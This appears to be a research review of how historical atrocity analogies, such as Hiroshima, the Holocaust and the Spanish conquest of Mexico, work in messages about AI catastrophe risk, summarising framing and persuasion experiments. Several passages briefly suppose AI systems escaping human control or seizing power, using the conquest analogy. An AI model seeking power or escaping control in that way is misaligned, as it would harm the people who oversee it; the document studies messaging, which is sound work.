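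An AI system might also cause a disaster by accident, because its designers misunderstood it, without anyone planning harm. A reactor accident is a more accurate comparison for this than any atrocity, though even that may understate how hard AI accidents are to manage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that nuclear accidents are probably easier to manage because bombs and power plants don't adapt intelligently. They add that the accident risks of AI can seem subtle or fantastic, whereas anyone can see why a bomb is dangerous.

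Someone who expects a villain may feel reassured by a polite chatbot and a well-meaning chief executive. But testing and incident reporting are useful because they can catch a dangerous system that nobody meant to build.

Intent does carry over when people use AI to commit an atrocity. In Rwanda, extremists used a radio station to spread hatred of Tutsi and to name people for killers to hunt. A regime that used AI to write such propaganda, identify members of a minority or direct drones at them would be committing the same kind of crime with newer tools. Someone warning about this hardly needs an analogy, because the past event is an example of the same danger.

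Comparing AI risk to the Rwandan genocide could give false comfort. The genocide's organisers needed many people to take part, and some people refused or hid their neighbours. AI could do some of the participants' work, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse. A lone attacker who used AI to help design a pathogen wouldn't need a movement, so anyone watching for militias and hate radio would get no warning.

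Misuse also calls for different safeguards than loss of control does. Criminal penalties and limits on access can deter or stop people with bad motives, but they don't help if the system itself is out of control. An audience that has heard only about misuse may conclude that AI is safe as long as the right government has it.

### Arguing from a disaster that happened to one that hasn't

Atrocity analogies compare a forecast AI catastrophe with events that already happened. In hindsight, people easily pick out the warnings that proved correct and forget the many warnings about things that never happened.

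Suppose experts issue 100 grave warnings, five of which come true, and officials ignore 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Anyone who studies only the disasters will find that officials ignored four of the five warnings. But officials also ignored 76 false warnings, so an ignored warning has a 4 in 80, or 5%, chance of being true, the same as any other. Past atrocities show that officials can dismiss a correct warning, but a warning isn't more likely to be correct because officials dismissed it. A 5% chance of extinction would still justify a good deal of precaution because of the stakes, with or without a historical analogy.

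The Hiroshima analogy also has a timing problem. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the world had seen what atomic bombs do to cities before countries negotiated over controlling them, and that future technologies may not provide such a demonstration in advance. Hatz found that several scholars also contrast the lack of agreement about AI risks with the consensus that followed the bombing. Someone who says "we acted after Hiroshima" may therefore imply that we should wait for a comparable AI disaster before acting.

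The years before the bombing are a closer match. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and some soon saw that it could lead to a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, according to one of the studies Hatz reviews. In 1944 Niels Bohr warned Churchill and then Roosevelt about a post-war arms race. They were arguing about a weapon that didn't exist yet, much as AI researchers now argue about future systems. Few audiences know this story, though, and it lacks the emotional force of the bombing.

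### The bomb as a reason to race

The history of the atomic bomb can be used to argue for racing as well as for restraint. The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Many people regard the project as a triumph of science and organisation, and some want to repeat it.

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people (The Washington Times, 2024). A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to double American scientific productivity within a decade by using AI. According to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration presents the programme as this generation's Manhattan Project. Some critics of the comparison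 object more to the Manhattan Project as a model than to the race itself. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) calls American leadership in AI vital but prefers to copy the Apollo programme because it involved more of society.

Campaigners for limits on AI, such as the group ControlAI, draw lessons from later efforts to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the plan's failure as a lesson in how reluctant countries are to give up sovereignty. It finds more hope in the later SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. The LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes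 people who want to race ahead, pause or do something in between, and its author is unsure which of the plan's lessons matter most for AI.

The plan's failure counts against the hope that horror will produce agreement. The United States presented the plan less than a year after Hiroshima, and the talks had failed by the end of 1946. According to one explanation Hatz reports, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Both governments could dread the bomb and still disagree about who should give it up.

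Following the nuclear comparison closely might strengthen the case for racing. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop providing an advantage. A listener who accepts this could decide that coming second in AI would be worse than coming second in nuclear weapons.

The officials who want a new Manhattan Project are invoking the effort to build the bomb, and a message about the bomb's victims might affect people differently. Still, a speaker who mentions Hiroshima without naming a policy leaves the audience to choose one. Someone who believes the bomb saved lives by ending the war may well conclude that the right country should build powerful AI first.

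### Limiting the comparison to one feature

The best reply to these mismatches is that an analogy doesn't have to match in every respect. A speaker can pick one feature, say what it shows and admit the differences. Logicians support this up to a point. According to one guideline in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy becomes more plausible as its conclusion becomes weaker. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed several ways in which other planets resemble Earth and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they might have inhabitants. Kokotajlo similarly concludes only that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

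A limited version for the public might read: "In 1519 about 500 Spaniards landed in Mexico. Within two and a half years, they and their local allies had brought down an empire of millions. History shows that a small force can defeat a much larger one. AI systems aren't conquistadors, though, and we don't know whether they will seek power." Every sentence is defensible, and together they rebut the claim that a few computer programs could never threaten billions of humans. They leave open whether an AI would try.

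The reply works less well when another historical event would make the same point. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause the seals in its rocket boosters to fail, and managers launched anyway. In that case, experts lost an argument about a dangerous technology even though no one meant any harm. The Holocaust is a worse match for showing that people ignore warnings, and using it brings in the Nazis without explaining anything more. Conquest is harder to replace as an analogy, because few peaceful events involve a small group seizing control of a large society.

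Listeners may also forget the stated limit of an analogy. Blanchette and Dunbar (2002), in *Representational change and analogy*, had people read about a topic along with an analogy to it. In a later memory test, they mistook conclusions that followed from the analogy for statements they had read about the topic. This happened even when the topic was unfamiliar, as the details of AI are to most people. Day and Gentner (2007) found that people used an earlier example to interpret a later one without being aware of it. Someone who read the text about Cortés might therefore remember reading that AI systems want to conquer the world.

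Nobody appears to have tested whether stating an analogy's limits prevents this in messages about AI, but it could help. Gentner notes that once people have matched two cases, differences between things in the same role tend to stand out. Many readers who match the AI to Cortés will notice for themselves that Cortés, unlike the AI, wanted gold, so a speaker who mentions the difference first loses little and may seem more honest.

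A disclaimer probably does less to soften the accusation in some comparisons. A speaker can say, "I don't mean that AI engineers are Nazis, only that people in large organisations stop asking questions." But the engineers will still hear their work mentioned alongside the Nazis, and they may reasonably wonder why the speaker didn't choose a different organisation.

Using more than one analogy can also limit the damage. *Analysis of key AI analogies* compares AI with seven things, including nuclear fission, climate change and electricity, and warns that relying on any one of them creates blind spots. A policy paper has room for several comparisons, but a speech or an advertisement may have room for only one, with one sentence about where it fails. For the conquest analogy, that sentence should be about motive.

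## Experiments that compare a present crisis to a past atrocity

A few researchers have measured the effects of likening a current event to an atrocity, or calling it by the name of one. Their experiments concern massacres, refugees and police violence, so the harm had begun before anyone drew the comparison. This limits how far the results apply to AI extinction, since nothing like it has begun.

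### The word "genocide" in a story about Congo

When mass killing broke out in Darfur, Sudan, in 2003, American and UN officials disagreed about whether it was genocide. Campaigners thought the word would oblige governments to act, while critics thought it would misrepresent a complicated war. Both sides assumed the word would influence the public. Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Ethan Weinberg tested that assumption in late October 2009 and published their full results in 2017.

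OpenGlobalRights' *Naming crimes* describes an experiment that gave a representative sample of Americans a mock newspaper story about the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the story, rebels from an ethnic minority had killed 20 police officers, and the government had responded by attacking civilians it suspected of helping them. The Red Cross estimated that the government had killed 20,000 civilians in three months and warned that hundreds of thousands more could die. A US State Department spokesman and the UN Secretary-General deplored the violence and called for a response. They called it the intentional killing of civilians in the neutral version and genocide in a second version. These two versions went to 300 people, about 150 each. A third version explicitly equated the violence with the Holocaust.

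The "genocide" story did make readers surer that the violence should be called genocide, but it didn't persuade many more of them to call it that. The share who said it should "definitely" be called genocide was 26% with the neutral story and 41% with the "genocide" story, while the share who said "probably" fell from 51% to 39%. Together, the two answers made up 77% of responses with the neutral story and 80% with the "genocide" story.

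Their other opinions barely differed. Valentino and Weinberg asked whether the perpetrators were evil, whether the victims were innocent, and which forms of intervention the United States should support. On a six-point scale, the "genocide" and neutral groups never differed by more than 0.3 points, and chance could explain every gap. The average gap across the questions was 0.23 points for "genocide" and 0.14 for the Holocaust comparison.

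Relabelling an event therefore doesn't necessarily change people's judgments about it. A reader can agree that a massacre is genocide and still hold the same views on who is to blame and whether to send troops. Similarly, a campaign might persuade people to call AI development an atrocity in the making without increasing support for a licensing law.

### Why the label made so little difference

Sample size is part of the explanation. The survey had a 94% chance of detecting a difference of half a point or more, so a large effect is unlikely, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 points. The small gaps were in the direction campaigners would want, but the same people answered all the questions, so a few extra supporters of intervention in the "genocide" group could have produced the whole pattern.

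The labels also had no reliable effect on support for freezing trade with Congo, which would cost Americans little, or on willingness to call the perpetrators evil, which requires no action. Reluctance to send soldiers therefore doesn't explain the result.

More plausibly, the label added little because the neutral story already reported 20,000 dead civilians, identified the government as the killer, and included two senior officials calling for a response. More than 70% of participants also agreed that "genocide" applies when a government tries to kill large numbers of civilians from a racial group to defeat a rebellion by some of the group's members. That is close to what the story described, so most readers could have thought of the word themselves. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the facts as well as the label, for example by giving some readers a much lower death toll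 or an unconfirmed one.

Research on other labels fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The blog of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies reports that calling an act of violence a "hate crime" had little effect on how people perceived it. *Is terrorism necessarily violent* describes a survey experiment in Israel in which labelling an adversary's nonviolent actions "terrorism" did influence people, especially those in the political centre. A shooting is plainly terrible whatever anyone calls it, but a nonviolent protest can seem legitimate or threatening depending on how it is described.

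By this reasoning, an atrocity comparison might influence readers more in a message about AI than it did in the Congo story, because no AI catastrophe has happened and readers have fewer facts to judge by. But a comparison to Hiroshima can hardly make extinction sound worse, and sceptical readers mainly doubt that extinction will happen. Readers of the Congo story did not doubt the deaths, which the Red Cross had reported, and only had to decide what to call them. Someone who compares AI to genocide is asking people to accept a forecast, and those who reject it have no event to which they could apply the word.

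The Congo experiment counts against the assumption, shared by both sides in the Darfur debate, that these words have great power of their own. If a comparison with an atrocity helps a warning about AI, it will probably be because readers learn something from it or consider something they hadn't before.

### Whether the word still means the same thing

The word "genocide" may affect Americans differently now than it did in 2009. In Verasight's *Nearly eight-in-ten Americans say the U.S. should act against genocide* (2025), 79% of adults said that the country has an obligation to act against an ongoing genocide. They disagreed about how it should act, with 28% favoring intervention by all necessary means, 26% limited intervention, and 25% only non-military measures. People can therefore accept the duty and still resist any particular way of carrying it out.

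People may also use the word "genocide" more freely than they used to. *Mansdorf Genocide Study Overview* (Mansdorf, 2026) reports that most participants in an American survey regarded Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide. Participants also applied the word, to varying degrees, to every other conflict the survey mentioned. The publisher is an Israeli policy centre with a stake in the answer, and the survey asked about Gaza first, which may have encouraged people to judge the other conflicts the same way. But if the finding is right, calling something genocide sets it apart less than it once did.

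*The Public Opinion of Genocide*, an experiment on the programme of an April 2026 conference, is designed to measure the effect of the word "genocide" directly. Participants read about the same crisis described as "genocide", "war crimes" or "war". The comparison with "war crimes" separates the effect of "genocide" from the effect of any serious accusation.

The effect of an accusation also depends on who makes it. Chaudoin and Lim studied accusations that a state has broken international law. Making an accusation improved people's opinion of the International Criminal Court's credibility but further lowered their opinion of the United States' credibility. An AI company that the public already distrusts might likewise lose credibility by invoking Hiroshima, while a respected scientist might not.

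### "Never again" as an argument about refugees

A comparison may be more persuasive when it leads to a definite recommendation. In *Never Again*, Wayne and Zhukov (2022) used an argument about Syrian refugees to test two lessons that people draw from the Holocaust. Between summer 2017 and winter 2018, they surveyed Holocaust survivors living in the United States, survivors' children and grandchildren, other American Jews, and non-Jewish white Americans. The analysis covers 1,527 people, including 121 survivors.

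Everyone read that supporters of admitting Syrian refugees worried that the refugees might die if the country kept them out, and that opponents worried about terrorists hiding among them. Wayne and Zhukov then varied the history at random:

- One group read nothing about the Holocaust.
- Another read about the *St. Louis*, a ship carrying Jews who had fled Nazi Germany, which the United States turned away. The text said that supporters of admission cited the imperative "to never again turn a blind eye to such slaughter".
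- The remaining group read about Hitler stirring up antisemitism before the Holocaust. The text said that opponents of admission cited the imperative never again to "go like lambs to the slaughter".

Participants then said whether the United States should admit more or fewer Syrian refugees, on a scale from 1 (greatly decrease) to 7 (greatly increase), where 4 meant no change.

| Average support for admitting refugees | No mention of the Holocaust | "Blind eye" text | "Lambs" text |
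|---|---|---|---|
| People with no survivor in the family | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Survivors and descendants | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The "blind eye" text had its largest effect on non-Jewish participants, whose average rose from 3.3 (favouring a small cut in admissions) to 4.1 (favouring no change). Among Jews without survivor relatives, the average rose from 4.2 to 4.8. Survivors and their descendants changed too little for Wayne and Zhukov to rule out chance, even though their answers were well below the top of the scale. They suggest that these participants had already thought about the question and had settled views.

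Among people without a family connection, support for refugees rose very slightly after they read the "lambs" text, perhaps because they took it as another reminder to protect a persecuted minority. Among survivors and descendants, support fell by 0.4 points, and the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. People can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same atrocity, depending partly on their own history.

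This is the best evidence here that an atrocity comparison can increase support for a policy. The *St. Louis* comparison had several advantages over the word "genocide" in the Congo story. Many readers probably hadn't heard of the ship, so the passage gave them new information. It described a past decision by their own government that closely resembled the present one, and the recommendation was obvious. But the text combined the ship's story, the slogan and a statement about what supporters believed, so nobody can tell which part was persuasive. Participants also answered right after reading it, so the effect may not have lasted.

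A message about AI would need several of these advantages. The closest equivalent would be a case where a government received a specific warning about a danger, had an affordable way to reduce it, and chose not to act. The speaker would also have to name a safeguard as simple as letting a ship dock. A general reference to the Holocaust has none of these features, so the result offers little support for using one.

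### Who accepts the comparison

Some of Wayne and Zhukov's participants commented on the comparison. One survivor wrote that the Holocaust "is not to be compared with Syrian refugees", arguing that Syrian militias had weapons to fight with. A Jewish participant without survivor relatives liked how the survey connected the two. These are only individual comments, but they show that a comparison can raise average support while some of the people closest to the history object to it.

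In 2018 a group of Holocaust survivors wrote a letter opposing the Israeli government's plan to deport African asylum seekers. The political scientist Gal Ariely used the letter in a survey experiment with Israeli Jews during Holocaust Remembrance Day (*Historical analogies under dispute*, 2022). Some participants accepted the comparison to the Holocaust, some rejected it and some were ambivalent. Aspects of national identity explained these differences, but demographic characteristics didn't. People who took part in the day's commemorations were more likely to accept the comparison.

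Few people, if any, have a better claim to draw a Holocaust comparison than survivors, yet some Israelis rejected comparisons that survivors made. A technology executive or an AI campaigner lacks that standing and should probably expect more rejection, at least from listeners for whom the Holocaust is part of their identity.

The American results may not even apply to Jews in other countries. Wayne, Damann and Fachter (2023) surveyed 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of Holocaust survivors, for *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel*. Having a survivor in the family made little difference to their attitudes towards other groups. Beliefs about the past victimisation of the Jewish and Israeli people as a whole predicted those attitudes better, and Israelis absorb these beliefs from their society whether or not their relatives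 were victims. Someone planning an international campaign on AI therefore can't assume that the Holocaust will prompt the same associations everywhere.

### Pinochet and the Chilean police

*Framing Police Violence* (Thaler, Mueller and Mosinger, 2023) examined a comparison between unusually close past and present cases, both from Chile. General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship killed or "disappeared" thousands of Chileans between 1973 and 1990. When police used violence against mass protests in 2019, many protesters saw the dictatorship's methods returning.

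GRIT Talks, a public lecture series, summarises research on comparisons between present crises and past atrocities in Chile and Nicaragua. Activists in both countries used these comparisons to mobilise protesters and keep them politically engaged despite violent repression. In a survey experiment, the historical comparison also increased Chileans' support for police reform a year later, after the protests had subsided. But it was most effective only when speakers targeted it carefully.

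Chileans still disagree about Pinochet, so it makes sense that the comparison needs targeting. People who regard the dictatorship as a crime will hear a serious charge against the police, while people who think it restored order may not hear a charge at all. If the comparison works mainly on those who already distrust the police, it can strengthen their support for reform and perhaps get them to act, but it won't win over many opponents. That could still be enough for a reform that is popular but has few active supporters.

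The Chilean result is hard to apply to AI because Chile's police had served the dictatorship, and many Chileans remember it or have relatives who do. A listener could therefore see the present violence as the same institution repeating its past conduct. AI companies have no comparable past, so a speaker who likens them to a murderous regime must rely on a more abstract resemblance. The result is better evidence about AI misuse, such as a government with a history of repression acquiring AI surveillance, than about AI systems escaping human control.

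### Learning about an atrocity without a comparison

Several other experiments measure the effects of learning about an atrocity rather than hearing it compared to a present crisis. Reading about the Holocaust may increase sympathy for persecuted people in general. But when people hear that a present policy resembles the Holocaust, they also have to decide whether to accept a claim about that policy, and perhaps an accusation against its supporters. They can reject both without disputing the history.

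*Do transitional justice museums persuade* (2020) describes an experiment in which people learned about a past atrocity. Researchers randomly chose Chilean university students to visit a museum that commemorates Pinochet's victims, and tested whether the visit changed their political attitudes and for how long. Such a museum can influence what visitors think about the present even though its exhibits deal only with the past.

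Firestone, Ditlmann and Turkoglu (2024), in *Confronting the past in a polarized present*, ran a survey experiment with 2,198 people in Germany to test three ways of presenting the Holocaust. One told the story of an individual victim, one emphasised the extent of the killing, and one focused on symbolic efforts at justice. All three increased people's intentions to commemorate the Holocaust and oppose antisemitism, and improved their attitudes towards minorities, even though confronting people with their own group's crimes can make them defensive. The effects were stable overall when the researchers surveyed the same people again three months later, in November 2023, after the war between Israel and Hamas had begun.

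Two of these outcomes, commemoration and opposition to antisemitism, are closely related to the Holocaust. Attitudes towards other minorities are less closely related, and AI policy is much less so. The differences between audiences may be more useful to a campaigner. The individual victim's story worked particularly well on supporters of the far right, while the other two presentations did more to make everyone else want to act. A message about Hiroshima might therefore have different effects depending on whether it describes one survivor or gives the death toll, so researchers should test the two separately.

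*The burden of history(?)* (Ariely, 2018) came closer to testing whether memories of an atrocity affect opinions about another group. In one experiment, 298 Israeli Jews read a school-textbook passage presenting the Holocaust as one of many genocides, one presenting it as unique, or a text about computer studies. None of the passages compared the Holocaust to Israel's treatment of asylum seekers. On a six-point scale of hostility to asylum seekers, the "many genocides" group averaged 3.54 and the computer-studies group 4.02 (Cohen's *d* of about 0.34). The "unique" group averaged 3.70 and did not differ reliably from either of the others.

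Ariely estimates that the texts explained about 7% of the variation in attitudes, but the paper's test results imply only 2 or 3%. The "many genocides" passage also mentioned Darfur, which may have reminded readers of the many Sudanese asylum seekers in Israel. Ariely therefore ran another experiment about whether Israeli hospitals should treat wounded Syrians. Opposition averaged 2.63 among people who read the passage and 2.96 among those who read about computers (*d* of about 0.23). Reading about the Holocaust seems to increase sympathy slightly, but these experiments don't show that the "many genocides" message does so more than the "unique" one.

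Only one of these projects directly compared learning about a past case with also being told what it resembles, and that case was a peace process. In *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues (2025) showed Jewish Israelis a three-minute video about the agreement that ended decades of violence in Northern Ireland. Some saw only the video, while others first heard an explicit comparison with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A control group watched a video about travelling in Belfast.

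In one experiment, a fellow Israeli drew the comparison. On a seven-point scale, support for compromise with the Palestinians averaged 4.14 in the control group, 4.58 among people who saw only the peace-process video, and 4.21 among those who also heard the comparison. Only the video without the comparison had a reliable effect. Shulman and colleagues repeated the test in August 2024, during the war in Gaza, with a short introduction that said political analysts had drawn the comparison. Neither version reliably increased support for compromise. The video alone strengthened people's belief that conflicts can change, while the version with the introduction had a weaker and less certain effect on that belief.

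Shulman and colleagues conclude that stating the comparison at the outset is generally ineffective. That is a little too strong, because the direct differences between the two versions on these measures were small enough that they could be due to chance. Their explanation is still plausible. An explicit comparison may make people defensive, or lead them to think about their own conflict before they have understood the other one.

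Participants who saw only the Northern Ireland video soon had to answer questions about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which pointed them towards the connection. Someone who reads an article about Hiroshima gets no such prompt and may never think of AI. The experiment therefore may not support describing Hiroshima and letting the audience make the connection to AI.

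## Experiments on other historical analogies in politics

In July 1950 President Harry Truman asked Congress to send troops to South Korea and cited "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", that appeasing an aggressor leads to war. Forty years later, supporters of war with Iraq compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents compared the Persian Gulf to Vietnam. Political scientists and psychologists have tested such arguments in experiments, one with more than 4,000 people. Most of the events they used were wars or diplomatic crises, so the results mainly show the effects of historical analogies in general, and only occasionally the added effect of an atrocity.

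### A fictional president explains a decision

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans between April 2023 and June 2024. Participants read about a foreign crisis set a few years in the future and how a fictional president, Stephen Richards, had decided to respond. Some read that Richards justified the decision with a historical analogy, while a control group read about the same decision without one. Participants then rated their agreement that Richards "chose the best strategy" on a five-point scale.

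| Crisis | Richards's decision | Analogy | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China prepares to seize Taiwan | Send the military to stop it | Munich Agreement with Hitler, 1938 | +0.21 in 2023, +0.34 in 2024 |
| China builds a missile base in Panama | Naval blockade | Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | +0.17 |
| Myanmar's government kills Rohingya civilians | Airstrikes | US intervention in Bosnia, 1995 | +0.30 |
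| Iran is about to build a nuclear weapon | Limited strikes, without overthrowing the government | Vietnam War or Philippine–American War | +0.02 |

These figures are adjusted for differences between the groups in age, party and other characteristics. Across all the studies, an analogy raised agreement by an average of 0.2 points, and the share of people who thought Richards had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points.

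The Iran analogies had no clear effect. That part of the study had 923 participants, and the margin of error, from about −0.13 to +0.17, excludes an effect as large as the average. Blair and colleagues suspect that the analogies didn't fit the decision closely enough, since Vietnam and the Philippines were reasons not to overthrow Iran's government rather than reasons to bomb its nuclear sites.

Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the failure. More than half the participants knew nothing about the Philippine–American War, compared with less than 7% for Vietnam, yet the two analogies did about equally well on the main question. The Vietnam analogy did better on some other questions, such as whether the policy would succeed.

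Bosnia is the only source in the table that clearly counts as an atrocity. Richards recalled that Serb violence had killed tens of thousands of civilians and that American airstrikes had helped end the war. The comparison made participants more confident that airstrikes would work in Myanmar, a belief that Witte's model calls response efficacy. It didn't reliably increase their sense that the United States had a moral obligation to protect the Rohingya, which was already strong in the control group and so had little room to rise.

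Blair and colleagues also varied the moral of the Bosnian story. One version called the intervention a success because it saved lives, and the other called it a failure because it came too late. They expected the failure to be more persuasive, since people tend to give more weight to bad news than to good. The two versions differed by 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance. A campaigner may therefore be able to describe a catastrophe that somebody stopped instead of one that nobody prevented.

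### Why the analogies helped

The analogies improved people's opinion of Richards more than their opinion of the policy. The share who considered Richards intelligent, competent and knowledgeable about history rose by 14.2 percentage points. The share who expected the policy to succeed rose by 7.8 points, the share who thought its benefits outweighed its costs rose by 5.8 points, and the share who saw a moral obligation to act rose by 4.6 points. Only the Munich analogy reliably affected the share who saw a moral obligation.

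Blair and colleagues interpret these changes as how analogies persuade. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that analogies persuade at all, because the researchers randomised only the analogy. People might have come to like the decision for another reason, then rated Richards as more intelligent because they liked it. It is also unsurprising that a president who recounts the history of the 1930s seems to know history. In the 2023 study, Richards's better image didn't make people more likely to approve of the president's performance or vote for re-election.

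The same study found no reliable change in how worried, angry, fearful or patriotic the policy made people feel. The analogies seem to have worked more as arguments than as fear appeals.

The analogies may also have worked simply because they gave readers a reason. In most of the comparisons, the control group read no justification. The 2024 study of the Taiwan crisis therefore added two justifications that were not analogies. In one, Richards cited a gut feeling that China would go on to take more territory. In the other, Richards attributed the same judgment to government experts who had studied China for decades.

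The Munich analogy beat no justification by 0.34 points, the gut feeling by 0.17 and the experts by 0.08, though the last gap could easily be due to chance. The gut feeling therefore achieved roughly half of the analogy's gain over no justification, and the experts roughly three quarters. Most of the benefit came from offering a reason, and the Munich analogy added little to what experts could provide. The published version of the research, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), similarly treats analogies as one effective tool among many.

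The control texts about China may also have exaggerated the benefit of the analogies. In those texts, Richards said that the country had "never faced a threat like this before", which could have made the decision sound like a gamble. The analogy versions left that sentence out. But the control text about Myanmar didn't contain it either, and the Bosnian analogy still did well.

### Does this contradict the Holocaust result?

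These gains seem to conflict with Valentino and Weinberg's finding that a Holocaust comparison made no reliable difference to opinions about killings in Congo. Whether they really do depends on statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a comparison of two groups at the usual 5% threshold, the formula is approximately:

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{true difference}}{SE} - 1.96\right)$$

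*SE* is the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new people. Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.55) is about 94%.

The Congo experiment had about 150 people per group and a 94% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points. This is enough to work out its chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, the average in Blair and colleagues' studies:

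1. **Find the standard error.** For 94% power, 0.5/*SE* − 1.96 must equal 1.55, so *SE* is 0.5/3.51, or about 0.142 points.
2. **Use the smaller difference.** 0.2/0.142 − 1.96 is about −0.55, and Φ(−0.55) is about 29%.
3. **Find the sample that would be large enough.** For 80% power, which researchers usually aim for, 0.2/*SE* − 1.96 must equal 0.84, so *SE* has to fall to about 0.071. That is half its actual value. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the group size, halving it takes four times as many people, or just under 600 per group.

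So if the Holocaust comparison had worked as well as Richards's analogies, an experiment of this size would still have missed the effect about seven times out of ten. The Congo questions had six points instead of five, and an effect of 0.2 on a five-point scale corresponds to about 0.25 on a six-point one. Adjusting for this raises the chance of detecting the effect to about 42%.

The average gap for the Holocaust comparison was 0.14 points. If that group was about as large as the others, the margin of error on a single question was about ±0.28 points. The true effect could have been anything from slightly negative to about 0.4, a range that includes the gains in Blair and colleagues' studies. The two sets of results are compatible, but that isn't evidence that the Holocaust comparison worked.

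It could also work less well, because the Congo text used the Holocaust to describe the killing, whereas Richards used Munich and Bosnia to defend a particular decision. The failure of the Iran analogies suggests that an analogy's connection to the policy matters.

Blair and colleagues' studies show how easily a small sample hides an effect. In 2023, with roughly 300 people per group in each crisis, neither the Munich analogy nor the Cuban Missile Crisis analogy reliably changed how likely people thought the policy was to succeed. When the researchers combined the data from the two crises, the increase was statistically significant.

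### Whether a lesson of history changes forecasts

Richards's readers judged a response to a crisis that the text presented as real, whereas someone who warns about AI extinction is asking people to accept a forecast. In the four experiments by Ghilani and colleagues, participants read a "lesson" from the past and then predicted how a current event would turn out.

The experiments on Iran involved 132 students, mostly Belgian, in March 2015 and 392 British adults in August 2016. Some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany in the Versailles Treaty had helped cause the Second World War, while others read that appeasement at Munich had helped cause it. In what they believed was an unrelated study, they then read a fake news article in which the United States was either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran. Finally, they estimated the chances that Iran would use its nuclear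 programme for civilian purposes, use it for military purposes, or abandon it.

Participants who applied the lesson of Munich should have expected conciliation to end badly, and those who applied the lesson of Versailles should have expected the same of toughness. On average, participants did neither. The expected pattern did appear in the Belgian study among people who reported knowing little about the news and the Iranian programme, and the British study showed a weaker version of it.

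In another experiment, 361 people read about American airstrikes against al-Qaeda in 1998. One version of the text said that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other said that they had prevented something worse. Participants then predicted whether Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State would succeed. Ghilani and colleagues report that those who read that the strikes had provoked the attacks were more pessimistic, by about 4 points on a 200-point scale. But the paper's table of unadjusted averages shows the opposite, and the groups' initial views were too similar for the adjustment to explain the reversal. Either the reported result or the table is probably mislabelled, so the finding needs checking.

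The remaining experiment, with 397 people, detected no effect. Participants read a text saying that Kosovo's independence referendum had been either a major or a minor cause of the war there, and predicted what would follow Catalonia's 2017 referendum. Both texts presented the Kosovo referendum as a cause, so they may have had similar effects.

The average *d* across all four experiments was −0.08, where the minus sign means forecasts moved in the direction of the lesson. This could easily be chance. Even if the effect is real, someone who had read a discouraging lesson would have only about a 52% chance of being more pessimistic than someone who hadn't. Among people whose self-reported knowledge of the current event was well below average, *d* was −0.24, which raises that chance to about 57%. Better-informed people showed no effect.

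The difference between informed and uninformed people is plausible, because someone with few facts has little else to base a forecast on. But it isn't well established. Ghilani and colleagues found it while exploring the data from the Belgian study, and when they allowed the true effect to vary between experiments, the effect on less-informed people was no longer clearly different from zero. In the Catalan experiment, people who scored low on a true-or-false quiz about the referendum weren't more susceptible.

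Blair and colleagues also expected less knowledgeable people to be easier to persuade, but found no sign that they were. The two teams measured knowledge differently. Blair and colleagues asked general questions, such as which country the United States had opposed in the Cold War. Their crises were set in the future, so nobody could know how they were unfolding. Ghilani and colleagues asked people how much they knew about events in the news.

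In the airstrike experiment, people who thought the two military campaigns had little in common responded to the lesson about as much as people who found the comparison sound. An analogy's lesson may therefore influence listeners who reject the comparison, although the effect in this experiment was small.

### Irrelevant resemblances and the choice of roles

An older experiment suggests that an analogy can influence people without any argument. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students to recommend a response to a hypothetical international crisis. Details in the description that resembled past events affected the students' recommendations, even though these details had no bearing on what to do. Gilovich had found the same effect in sportswriters and football coaches, who rated an imaginary player more highly when the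 description included an irrelevant comparison to a current professional in the same position.

The sample is small and more than 40 years old, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the experiment shows one way an AI analogy could persuade people more than it should. A speaker who mentions a secret laboratory in the desert might make listeners think of the atomic bomb, even if the location has nothing to do with how dangerous the system is.

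A speaker can also influence how people fill the roles in an analogy, but only partly. Spellman and Holyoak followed their Gulf War survey with an experiment on 76 students in February and March 1991. Each student read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but with different emphases, and then matched the leaders and countries of the Gulf War to those of the 1940s. Most students who read the history that emphasised Churchill and Britain matched George Bush to Churchill and the United States to Britain. Those who read the history that emphasised Roosevelt and the United States tended to match Bush to Roosevelt and the United States of 1991 to the United States of the 1940s.

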